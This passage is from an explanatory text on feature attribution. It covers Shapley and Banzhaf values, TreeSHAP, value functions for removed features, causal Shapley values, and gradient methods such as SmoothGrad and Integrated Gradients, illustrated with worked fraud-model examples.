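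Choosing the masks also takes time. An earlier adaptive method needed 18 hours for 2,048 runs on the crime data, while ShapleyOG needs less than a minute. At 8,192 runs, choosing the masks still adds about 15 minutes on the larger tasks. Rundel and colleagues found that their method gave the lowest error for a given total time when one model run takes at least a tenth of a second. When a run takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP was quicker. Non-adaptive methods were more accurate on a few tasks with 20 or fewer features, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why.

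These budgets still require a lot of computation for large models and long inputs. Pollard and Wray applied sampled Shapley values to models that answer questions about videos, treating each word and each of up to 180 frames as a feature. The computation took so long that they used only 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. For text classifiers with 5,000 features, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that neither KernelSHAP nor permutation-style sampling could resolve the attributions with 1,000 samples.

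### Exact values for trees

For some models, there is probably no general shortcut for computing exact Shapley values. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, cite proofs that computing them is #P-hard for neural networks. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and every known algorithm for that takes exponential time in the worst case. Shapley values can depend on such counts. For example, if the score is 1 for masks that satisfy a formula and 0 for all others, the Shapley values depend on how many masks of each size satisfy the formula.

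Computing Shapley values exactly is hard in the worst case, but some models have a structure that makes it efficient. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists efficient exact methods for linear models, decision trees, Gaussian processes and certain graph neural networks, among others. The methods for trees matter most in practice because many models of tabular data are tree ensembles.

TreeSHAP, the algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues, follows the branch that fits the input when a split uses a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. Suppose half the patients have a fever and, independently, half have a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the fever tree's average prediction is 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when one is known and 80 when both are known.

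Applying this rule to every subset of M features would take time of order T·L·2^M, where T is the number of trees and L the largest number of leaves in a tree. TreeSHAP instead sends all the subsets down the tree together:

1. Start at the root with a list that records the total weight of the subsets, grouped by how many features they contain. The grouping is necessary because Shapley weights depend on the size of the set.
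2. At each split, update the list for both branches. Subsets that include the split's feature all go down the input's own branch, and the others divide according to the shares of training rows.
3. If the same feature appeared higher up the path, undo its earlier update first, so that it counts only once.
4. At a leaf, take each feature on the path in turn and undo its update. The remaining weight, times the leaf's value, times the difference that knowing the feature makes to reaching the leaf, is the feature's contribution from that leaf.

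For fever and the leaf worth 80, the remaining weight is 0.75, the average of 1 (cough known) and 0.5 (cough unknown). Knowing about the fever raises the chance of following the fever branch from 0.5 to 1. Fever's contribution is 0.75 × 0.5 × 80 = 30, half of the 60-point increase. The other leaves add nothing because they are worth 0.

The running time is of order T·L·D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Linearity allows the results to be added over the trees. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction of an ensemble with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. One drawback is that the rule for unknown features depends on how the tree is built, so two trees that compute the same function can receive different attributions.

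Nadel and Wettenstein avoid this dependence by taking the unknown values from a background dataset and averaging the results. For each pairing of an input with a background row, they turn every leaf into a logical condition. For example, a leaf worth 4 points might be reached only if the patient's age is known and the sugar level is not. If age is introduced first, it adds 4 points and sugar then removes them. If sugar is introduced first, the leaf can't be reached, so neither feature changes the score. Averaged over the two orders, age receives 2 and sugar −2. A similar closed formula covers conditions of any length. With 3 million inputs, 5 million background rows and 127 features, their program took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

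### The Banzhaf value

The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight. The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, gives every set the same weight. It is the average score over masks that keep the feature minus the average over masks that remove it:

βi = E[ v(S) | i is in S ] − E[ v(S) | i is not in S ].

The Banzhaf value is also the coefficient that LIME returns with equal weights, so the attribution for the flagged payment is again (2, 3, 3). It matches the Shapley value here because the two rules differ only for joint effects of three or more features. For a joint term α_T, the Shapley value gives each feature in T an amount α_T/|T|, and the Banzhaf value gives each α_T/2^(|T|−1). If three features share a joint term of 6 points, each gets 2 under Shapley but 1.5 under Banzhaf, which leaves 1.5 points unassigned. The Banzhaf value therefore fails efficiency,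 though it satisfies symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom.

This also explains why LIME's total shrank in Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis when a shape was split over several superpixels. With five superpixels, the Shapley value would give each 1/5.

A weighted version includes each of the other features with probability p, instead of always 1/2. In the fraud model, the weighted value of recent payments is 6p, the chance that distance is present times the 6 points they then add. Several methods turn out to be special cases:

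| p | Attribution | Equivalent method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0, 0) | Adding each feature alone to the reference |
| 1/2 | (2, 3, 3) | Banzhaf value, and LIME with equal weights |
| 2/3 | (2, 4, 4) | LIME with a mask's weight halved for each removed feature |
| 1 | (2, 6, 6) | Occlusion |
| average over all p from 0 to 1 | (2, 3, 3) | Shapley value |

The result in the last row holds in general. If we draw p uniformly at random and then include each feature with probability p, every set size is equally likely, which is the Shapley weighting.

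Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, calculate Shapley values for trees faster by averaging weighted Banzhaf values. For a tree, the weighted Banzhaf value is a polynomial in p, so a standard integration rule can find its average from a few well-chosen values of p. In their experiments, eight values were enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic, even for deep trees. On 12 ensembles, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. For 1,000 inputs to an ensemble of 10,000 trees, the time fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. The method is also more accurate on very deep trees, because rounding errors make TreeSHAP unstable beyond a depth of 32. They have merged the CPU version into XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles.

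Some researchers prefer the Banzhaf value for tree models. Wettenstein and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison which found that it often gives explanations similar to the Shapley value's and is less sensitive to rounding. However, Banzhaf values need not add up to the score, which matters if people will read them as shares of it.

### Reporting joint effects instead of dividing them

Any rule that returns one number per feature hides how the features combine. The scores 6·x2·x3 and 6·max(x2, x3) both have Shapley values of 3 and 3 for these features, although the first needs both features and the second needs only one. An interaction index reports the joint effect as a number of its own. For features i and j and a set S that contains neither, the joint effect is

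Δij(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which is what the pair adds beyond the sum of its members' separate effects. The Shapley interaction index averages this over all such sets, with weights |S|!·(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Lundberg and colleagues assign half of the result to each feature of the pair and subtract these halves from the feature's Shapley value. The remainder is the feature's main effect.

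| Score at (1, 1) | Shapley values | Main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6·x2·x3 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | 6 |
| 6·max(x2, x3) | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 | −6 |

A positive interaction means that the features reinforce each other, and a negative one means that they are at least partly redundant. For the flagged payment, size has a main effect of 2, and recent payments and distance have an interaction of 6. This summarizes the formula accurately without requiring a decision about how to split the 6 points between the two features.

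The interaction between two features also equals the Shapley value of one when the other is always known, minus its Shapley value when the other is always unknown. TreeSHAP can therefore compute the interactions between all pairs by running twice for each feature, but the running time grows quickly with the number of features. For 100 images with 784 pixels each, TreeSHAP failed to finish within 10 minutes on two large ensembles, while Quadrature-TreeSHAP took 12.9 and 3.4 seconds, respectively.

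Pairwise indices can mislead when three features act together. For the score 6·x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), each pair receives an interaction of 3 and each feature a main effect of −1, although no feature lowers the score in any combination. The main effects are negative because the three-way effect is described in terms of pairs, whose interactions total 9, and the main effects must bring the sum back to 6.

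Higher-order indices avoid this by giving triples and larger groups their own numbers. Wettenstein and colleagues computed all the three-way interactions for one input to a large ensemble with 54 features in about 1 second, while an earlier algorithm took 25 seconds. The output is long, however, because 54 features form 1,431 pairs and 24,804 triples.

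## What should replace a removed feature?

In the fraud example, every removed feature takes the value 0. Real data rarely have such an obvious replacement. In a model that prices flats, for example, 0 is a poor replacement for floor area because no flat has a floor area of 0. The analyst therefore has to choose a value function before dividing credit among the features.

### Three value functions

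Let x be the input, S the set of known features, "rest" the other features, and X a random row of the data. Three definitions of v(S) are common.

- Fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest). Unknown features take their values from one reference input r.
- Marginal average: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. The known values overwrite the corresponding entries in many rows of data, and v(S) is the average score of the resulting inputs.
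- Conditional average: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Only rows that agree with x on the known features enter the average.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare the fixed-reference, marginal and conditional versions, and point out that the marginal version is the fixed-reference version averaged over references. Many papers call the marginal average "interventional" and the conditional average "observational" or "on-manifold". The two averages agree if the features are independent, because knowing some features then reveals nothing about the rest.

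The value functions give different results when one column duplicates another. Suppose a bank records three binary features for each payment. Feature x1 is 1 for a large payment, x2 is 1 for a busy card, and x3 is a copy of x2 stored in a second system. In the data, x1 and x2 are independent, and each is 1 half the time. The model g = 2·x1 + 6·x2 does not use x3. A payment at (1, 1, 1) scores 8, and the average score is 4. With x1 unknown, the value functions are as follows.

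| Known features | Fixed reference (0, 0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| x2 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| x3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| x2 and x3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Learning that x1 is 1 adds 2 points in the fixed-reference column and 1 point in the others, whatever else is known. The fixed reference therefore gives the attribution (2, 6, 0), and the marginal average gives (1, 3, 0). Under the conditional average, x3 is as informative as x2. Whichever of the two is learned first adds 3 points and the other adds nothing, so the attribution is (1, 1.5, 1.5). The model never uses x3, yet x3 gets half the credit that x2 would otherwise receive. The null player axiom doesn't rule this out because, as Sundararajan and Najmi explain, it applies to the value function, not the model.

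An unused feature can receive credit without being an exact copy of a used one. Suppose the score is w·x2 and x3 is unused, where x2 and x3 are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, equal variance and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of x3 is then ½·ρ·w·x3, and the value of x2 is w·x2 minus that same amount.

### The case for the marginal average

SHAP is defined with a conditional average, but its estimators usually use the marginal average instead. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal average is the correct choice and that trying to approximate the conditional average more closely is a mistake.

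Their argument treats the model as a small causal system, whose inputs cause its output. They distinguish the real features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the program. In the world, a busy card always comes with two matching records. But an engineer can type 1 into the program's slot for x3 and leave the slot for x2 alone. To find out what an input does to the output, we should set it by hand and let the remaining inputs vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value set by intervention, this gives

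E[ f | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

which is the marginal average. The calculation needs no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the only causal relation involved is the one between the program's inputs and its output.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, including models of smartphone sensor data, and found larger errors with the conditional average. However, they defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiment therefore measures how much the two definitions differ, but it can't show which one to prefer.

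### Off-distribution inputs

The marginal average can run the model on inputs that never occur. To score the mask that keeps only x3, it combines x3 = 1 with rows in which x2 is 0, which produces payments whose two records of the same fact disagree. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with a third column that is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third column almost always leaves a value that is not that product. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to constrain how the model scores them.

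Suppose someone adds 100·(x2 − x3) to g. The extra term is 0 for every payment in the data, so the predictions for those payments don't change, and the conditional attribution is still (1, 1.5, 1.5). The marginal attribution becomes (1, 53, −50). Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that any two models that agree on all realistic inputs receive the same conditional attributions, while their marginal attributions can differ.

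A defender of the marginal average could reply that the two models are different. If one of the bank's systems failed and the columns no longer matched, the second model's scores would swing by 100 points, and a warning would be useful. This is a good reply for a formula with a known weakness, but it is less convincing for a neural network, because the network's scores on impossible inputs are largely an accident of training, and the marginal average mixes them into the explanation of an ordinary prediction. A model's builder can also manipulate these scores deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates.

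Frye and colleagues compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on synthetic data where the correct answer was known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each, all noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite bit. A tree-based outlier detector separated the groups perfectly, so the correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those five features. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values, which Frye and colleagues could calculate from the known distribution, failed far less often. Marginal values did worse because they splice together features from different points. Splicing two normal points with opposite bits produces an outlier, so the detector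 flagged inputs that were supposed to represent normal data.

### Does a model use a feature it never reads?

Both sides of the dispute use discrimination audits to support their case. Frye and colleagues trained a network on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in the output when the input for sex was switched. The modified network agreed with the original on over 98.5% of the data and had the same accuracy. Averaged over the data, its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor who relied on the marginal values would have cleared the modified network, even though it treats people almost exactly as the original did.

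Sundararajan and Najmi draw the opposite conclusion from the same property. Even if a bank keeps a sensitive feature out of its model, the conditional attribution may give that feature a large value and lead an auditor to believe the model is sensitive to it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues showed this effect in a linear model of five-year mortality. The model didn't use body mass index, but the conditional attribution gave the index credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

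The disagreement is partly about the word "use". On the marginal view, a model uses a feature if changing that input alone changes the score, while on the conditional view, it uses a feature if the feature carries information about the score. The conditional value gives a useful warning of discrimination through proxies, but it doesn't establish that anything is wrong, since a nondiscriminatory model of a correlated quantity would produce the same warning. Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal proxies.

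### Estimating the conditional average

Marginal averages need only a sample of rows. Conditional averages are hard to estimate because few rows, and often none, match the input on several features at once. Sundararajan and Najmi show that computing them directly from the raw data can make the attributions meaningless. When every value in the input is unique, knowing any single feature leaves only one matching row, the input itself. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model computes. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and seven of the model's ten features had a weight of zero. The conditional method gave credit to those seven, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, it gave all ten features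 identical attributions.

A common remedy is to model the dependence between features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) keeps KernelSHAP's regression and replaces only its rule for unknown features. One version assumes all features are jointly Gaussian, which gives an exact formula for the unknown ones. A more flexible version, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's distribution and assumes a Gaussian pattern of dependence. The empirical version averages over training rows and gives more weight to those that resemble the input on the known features. This works well with up to about three known features, but beyond that too few rows are close, so the best version switches to the Gaussian formula. The table gives the mean absolute error in a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features.

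| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Similar rows | 0.307 |
| Similar rows, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

Aas and colleagues take the conditional Shapley value as the truth here, so the table shows how well each method estimates that quantity, not whether it is the right quantity to estimate. The choice of quantity matters in practice. For one customer in a 28-feature mortgage default model, their method estimated that one group of correlated features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, while KernelSHAP estimated that the same group lowered it the most.

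TreeSHAP's poor result arises because a tree contains no information about features it doesn't use, so, as Kumar and colleagues note, TreeSHAP can't give credit to an unused copy of a feature. The result is surprising because the branch weights come from the training rows and seem to estimate a conditional average. Frye and colleagues likewise found that TreeSHAP's results roughly tracked the marginal values. If someone reports "SHAP values" from a tree model without naming the setting, readers can't tell how removed features were defined.

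Frye and colleagues developed two estimators for data with many features. One trains a generative model to propose values for the unknown features. The other trains a second network to predict the original model's score from the known features alone, with −1 in the empty slots. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average score given the known features, so this second network, if well trained, returns the conditional value directly. On a drug-use dataset small enough to calculate the lowest achievable squared error, 0.0436, the second network reached 0.0441, the generative model 0.0536 and marginal splicing 0.0634. The second network also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the generative model, but it has to be retrained for each model being explained, while one generative model can be reused for every model of the same data.

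Either way, the explanation of one model depends on a second model, of the data, and errors in the second model will appear as feature contributions. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the need to model these averages a disadvantage of the conditional choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still list this modeling as a requirement.

### True to the model or true to the data

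Chen and colleagues propose that the choice between marginal and conditional values should depend on the purpose. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and suited to explaining how a particular program reaches its outputs. Someone who uses the model as a tool to study the world is better served by conditional values, which are "true to the data".

Their example of the first purpose is someone whose loan application a bank has rejected. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average in turn. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was to be expected, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, a feature's marginal value is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its mean. The test also changes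 each input in isolation, whereas a real applicant who raises her income may change other inputs as well.

For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The lasso tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so ranking the genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. But the elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. A scientist may therefore do better to choose a model that spreads weight over correlated features than to use conditional values to spread the credit afterwards.

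Frye and colleagues' own theory supports this division of labour. They prove that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional attributions come to describe how well each feature predicts the outcome. In the drug data, the conditional values for one random forest agreed with the results of training 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of ten features. This is useful for studying the data, but it also means that two excellent models would have nearly the same conditional values even if they used different inputs.

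Kumar and colleagues reject both options. They object to marginal values because of the off-distribution inputs. Apart from the difficulty of estimation, their main objection to conditional values is that the attribution depends on which redundant features the analyst includes. Take the score 12·x1·x2, with x1 and x2 again as fair coins. At (1, 1), each feature receives 4.5. If the analyst adds x3, a copy of x2, the conditional values for x1, x2 and x3 are 5, 2 and 2. The share of x1 rises even though the model is the same and x1 is unrelated to the copy.

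Aas and colleagues suggest grouping strongly correlated features and reporting the sum for each group. This works for the model g, where x2 and x3 together receive 3 points under either average. In the product example, adding their individual values gives the pair only 4. Treating x2 and x3 as a single feature from the start restores the 4.5 but gives no separate value for either column.

Another compromise is to report both effects. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. For the copied column, all 1.5 points would come from dependence.

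### Causal Shapley values

The conditional average treats correlation as symmetric, so it gives x2 and x3 equal credit whichever of them is the copy. Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values in 2020 to take account of the direction. Their value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

It looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but here the intervention changes the features in the world rather than only the model's inputs. Changing a cause therefore also changes its effects before their values reach the model.

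An earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, keeps the conditional average but uses only orders in which causes come before their effects. The two proposals can disagree, as they do for the model g.

| Relation between x2 and x3 | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| x2 causes x3 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| x3 causes x2 | (1, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0, 3) |
| A third factor causes both | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1.5, 1.5) |

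If x3 causes x2, intervening on x3 changes the score through x2, so x3 should get some credit even though the model doesn't use it. This seems a sensible answer for the loan applicant, who wants to know what would happen if her circumstances changed.

Causal Shapley values require a causal graph of the features, which analysts seldom have. Asymmetric values can work with partial causal knowledge, but Kumar and colleagues consider their sensitivity to the analyst's assumptions a significant limitation. The last two rows of the table illustrate the problem, since the data alone can't distinguish them. Still, *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

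### Filling the gaps in images

Images raise the same question, since a removed region has to be filled with something. The simplest fill is a constant colour, such as the grey of Zeiler and Fergus's squares or the black of RISE's masks. Suppose a classifier's score contains the term −4 times the brightness of one region, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and the region is black. A black fill leaves the region unchanged, so its contribution is 0 even though its darkness affects the score. The contribution is +2 with a mid-grey fill and +4 with a white one.

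Blurring avoids having to choose a replacement colour and doesn't create the sharp edges of a pasted square. It removes fine detail such as fur or lettering, but leaves a large patch of even colour almost unchanged, so the patch seems unimportant. Two methods from 2019, by Chang and colleagues and by Agarwal and Nguyen, instead use a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. This keeps the image closer to the training data and brings the method closer to the conditional average, but it also introduces the same ambiguity as that average. If the generator paints a missing head back onto a dog's body, the score hardly falls, even if the classifier relies on the head.

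Frye and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows how much the fill can matter. They explained the same predictions of one network with two different fills. The marginal version filled missing pixels from other digits, which produced jumbles of strokes. The network could make sensible predictions only when most of the original pixels remained, and the resulting maps were faint and scattered. The conditional version, estimated with a second network, gave maps that clearly showed the pen strokes, and it needed far fewer pixels to predict the original score. Its mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.045 for the marginal version.

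The lower error shows that the second network estimates the missing information well. The clearer maps are weaker evidence, because a conditional attribution reflects the structure of the digits as well as the classifier's behaviour. It would show clear strokes for any classifier that gave the same outputs on real digits.

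## What do gradients say about each feature's contribution?

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all remove features, so their results depend on what replaces the removed values. A gradient needs no replacement values because it measures how the score responds to very small changes from the features' actual values. It consists of one partial derivative per feature. The derivative ∂f/∂xi is the change in the score per unit of change in feature i, with the other features and the model's parameters held fixed.

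Backpropagation computes the slope of the score with respect to each feature by applying the chain rule from the score back to the input. Developers use the same procedure to train neural networks, but with slopes with respect to the parameters. One backward pass gives the slopes for all features, whether the input is a payment with 3 features or a colour image with 150,000 values. The analyst needs access to the model's internals, and the score has to vary smoothly with the input. A decision tree's gradient is useless because its slope is 0 almost everywhere.

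In the fraud model, the slopes are 2, 12·x2·x3 and 6·x2², so the gradient at (1, 1, 1) is (2, 12, 6). If recent payments fall by 0.01, the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 0.12, and the actual drop is 0.119. If recent payments fall to 0, it predicts a drop of 12, but the score falls by only 6. The gradient describes how the score responds to small changes in the input and can be badly wrong about larger ones.

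### From slopes to contributions

A slope isn't a contribution, because it depends on the feature's units. If the bank recorded distance in kilometres, with 1,000 km at the top of the scale, the slope for distance would be 0.006 per kilometre. Distance would drop from second place to last, although the model is the same. Multiplying each slope by the difference between the feature's value and its reference value removes the units:

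(xi − ri)·∂f/∂xi.

In a linear model, multiplying the gradient with respect to a feature by the feature's difference from its reference value gives exactly the feature's contribution, wi·(xi − ri). Sundararajan and colleagues therefore consider this product a reasonable starting point for deep networks. With a reference of 0, the method is called gradient times input.

In the fraud example, gradient times input gives (2, 12, 6), which adds up to 20 instead of 8. It counts the joint term three times, once for each factor in x2·x2·x3, whereas occlusion counted it twice.

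Gradient times input can also miss a contribution entirely. Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input,

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign x a contribution of 0, even though x alone raised the score. This problem, called saturation, can arise whenever a classifier has so much evidence for a class that slightly more or less doesn't change the score.

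### Noisy maps and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of images often look grainy, with high and low values side by side. Researchers generally attribute this to sharp fluctuations in the gradient, according to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022). Even a tiny ripple in the score can cause these fluctuations. For example, if the score is x + 0.01·sin(1000·x), the ripple never moves the score by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000·x), which swings between −9 and 11.

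SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds random noise ε to the input many times and averages the gradients:

E[ ∂f/∂xi (x + ε) ].

With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the ripple averages out and the result is 1. The average is also the exact gradient of a blurred score, E[f(x + ε)], so SmoothGrad in effect explains a smoothed version of the model. This helps when the ripples don't affect the classification. But some small changes to an image alter a classifier's output, and averaging can hide the model's sensitivity to them, so a cleaner map is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

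Averaging doesn't solve the other problems of gradients either. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad gives (2, 12, 6.06) for the flagged payment, almost the same as the plain gradient. In the saturated example at x = 2, the slope is 0 unless the noise pushes x below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, this happens in about three of every ten million samples. With a standard deviation of 1, it happens in 16% of samples, and the average slope is 0.16.

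### The freedom that softmax leaves

Srinivas and Fleuret raised a different objection, which concerns the choice of score. A classifier with several classes usually converts its logits f_c to probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = e^(f_c) / Σ e^(f_k),

where the sum runs over all classes k. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, the numerator and denominator both grow by the factor e^(g(x)), and the probabilities stay the same. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the training labels can't determine g. But the gradient of every logit includes the gradient of g.

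Suppose the bank's model has two logits, the fraud score f and a constant 0 for legitimate payments. Adding 20·x1 to both logits changes no probability, but the gradient of the fraud logit becomes (22, 12, 6), and payment size moves from last place to first. Shapley values for the fraud logit would change too, because payment size would gain the extra 20 points.

This argument shows that a logit's gradient can be unrelated to the classification, but not that it is unrelated in any particular network, because the initial parameters and the training procedure still influence g. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids the problem, because g cancels. The problem doesn't arise in a model with a single output for the log odds of fraud, because adding g to that output would change the prediction.

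### Integrated Gradients

The linear rule, slope times change, is exact as long as the slopes stay constant, and over a very small step they hardly change. Integrated Gradients therefore divides the straight line from the reference r to the input x into small steps, applies the linear rule to each step, and adds up the results for each feature. As the steps shrink, the total becomes an integral:

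φi = (xi − ri) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi ( r + α·(x − r) ) dα.

Here α is the fraction of the line already covered. The attribution is the feature's total change times its average slope along the line.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. When α grows by a small amount dα, feature i moves by (xi − ri)·dα and changes the score by its slope times that amount. The changes from all features add up to the change in the score over that step, and adding up all the steps gives f(x) − f(r).

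For the flagged payment, the line consists of the points (α, α, α). The slopes at these points are 2, 12·α² and 6·α². Their averages, 2, 4 and 2, are the features' attributions, which add up to 8. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full rise in the score.

Integrated Gradients gives recent payments 4 of the joint term's 6 points and distance the other 2, because x2 appears squared. In general, with a reference of 0, it divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. The exponents don't affect the Shapley split, which gave each feature 3 points.

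Integrated Gradients accounts for the score's change from 0 to 8, whereas the gradient estimates the effect of a slight change to the current input. In the saturated example, Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to x, although changing x slightly doesn't affect the output. An impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about such local behaviour.

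### Computing the integral

For a neural network, software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at several points along the line and averaging the results. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each. Using the midpoint of each step is often more accurate. The table compares the two methods for the fraud example.

| Calculation | Size | Recent payments | Distance | Total |
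|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 steps, midpoints | 2 | 3.94 | 1.97 | 7.91 |
| 4 steps, endpoints | 2 | 5.63 | 2.81 | 10.44 |
| 23 steps, endpoints | 2 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 8.40 |

By completeness, the exact attributions sum to 8, so the gap between the computed total and 8 is the numerical error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5% of the exact value, though a highly nonlinear translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

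The check can miss errors that cancel. For the score x2² − x3² at (1, 1), the exact attributions from (0, 0) are 1 and −1. Four steps, counting both endpoints, give 1.25 and −1.25, which still add up to the correct total of 0. Comparing the individual attributions before and after doubling the number of steps would reveal the error.

Even a few hundred gradients take far less time to compute than Shapley values for an image. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that going through the pixels of a 100 by 100 image in just one order takes 10,000 model runs.

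### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues justify Integrated Gradients with a set of axioms. Completeness and linearity have the same meaning as for the Shapley value. The others are:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions.
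- Dummy: a feature that the score doesn't depend on receives 0.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the score, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they receive equal attributions.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation, and some rules that trace scores back layer by layer fail implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms, but its symmetry axiom, symmetry preservation, is weaker than Shapley's. Recent payments and distance are interchangeable in the table of eight masks, so their Shapley values must be equal. But swapping them in the formula turns x2²·x3 into x3²·x2, so symmetry preservation doesn't apply, and Integrated Gradients can give them 4 and 2.

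The 2017 paper also made two uniqueness claims, and both needed correction. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Path methods add up slopes along a path from the reference to the input, which need not be straight. The paper based this claim on a 2004 theorem by Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its participants. But Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that Friedman assumed that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody's share is negative, and neither assumption holds for neural networks.

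Without those assumptions, the axioms allow some strange attributions. Suppose the path for the flagged payment raises recent payments, then distance, then lowers recent payments, lowers distance, and finally raises both again in the original order. The score rises by 6 each time distance is raised and falls by 6 when recent payments are lowered, so the attribution is (2, −6, 12). This satisfies all four axioms, but the attribution to recent payments is negative even though raising them never lowers the score.

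Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if moving features from their reference values towards their actual values never lowers the score. They proved that, for smooth scores, the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the averages over monotone paths, on which no feature ever reverses direction. The proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the score non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem, and then subtracts the linear part. The Shapley value is one such average, taken over the n! paths that move one feature at a time.

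The second claim was that Integrated Gradients is the only symmetry-preserving method that uses a single path. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a counterexample. The symmetry axiom restricts only features with equal values, so a method can use a different path for other inputs. The paper describes its counterexample as artificial and still calls the straight line the simplest choice.

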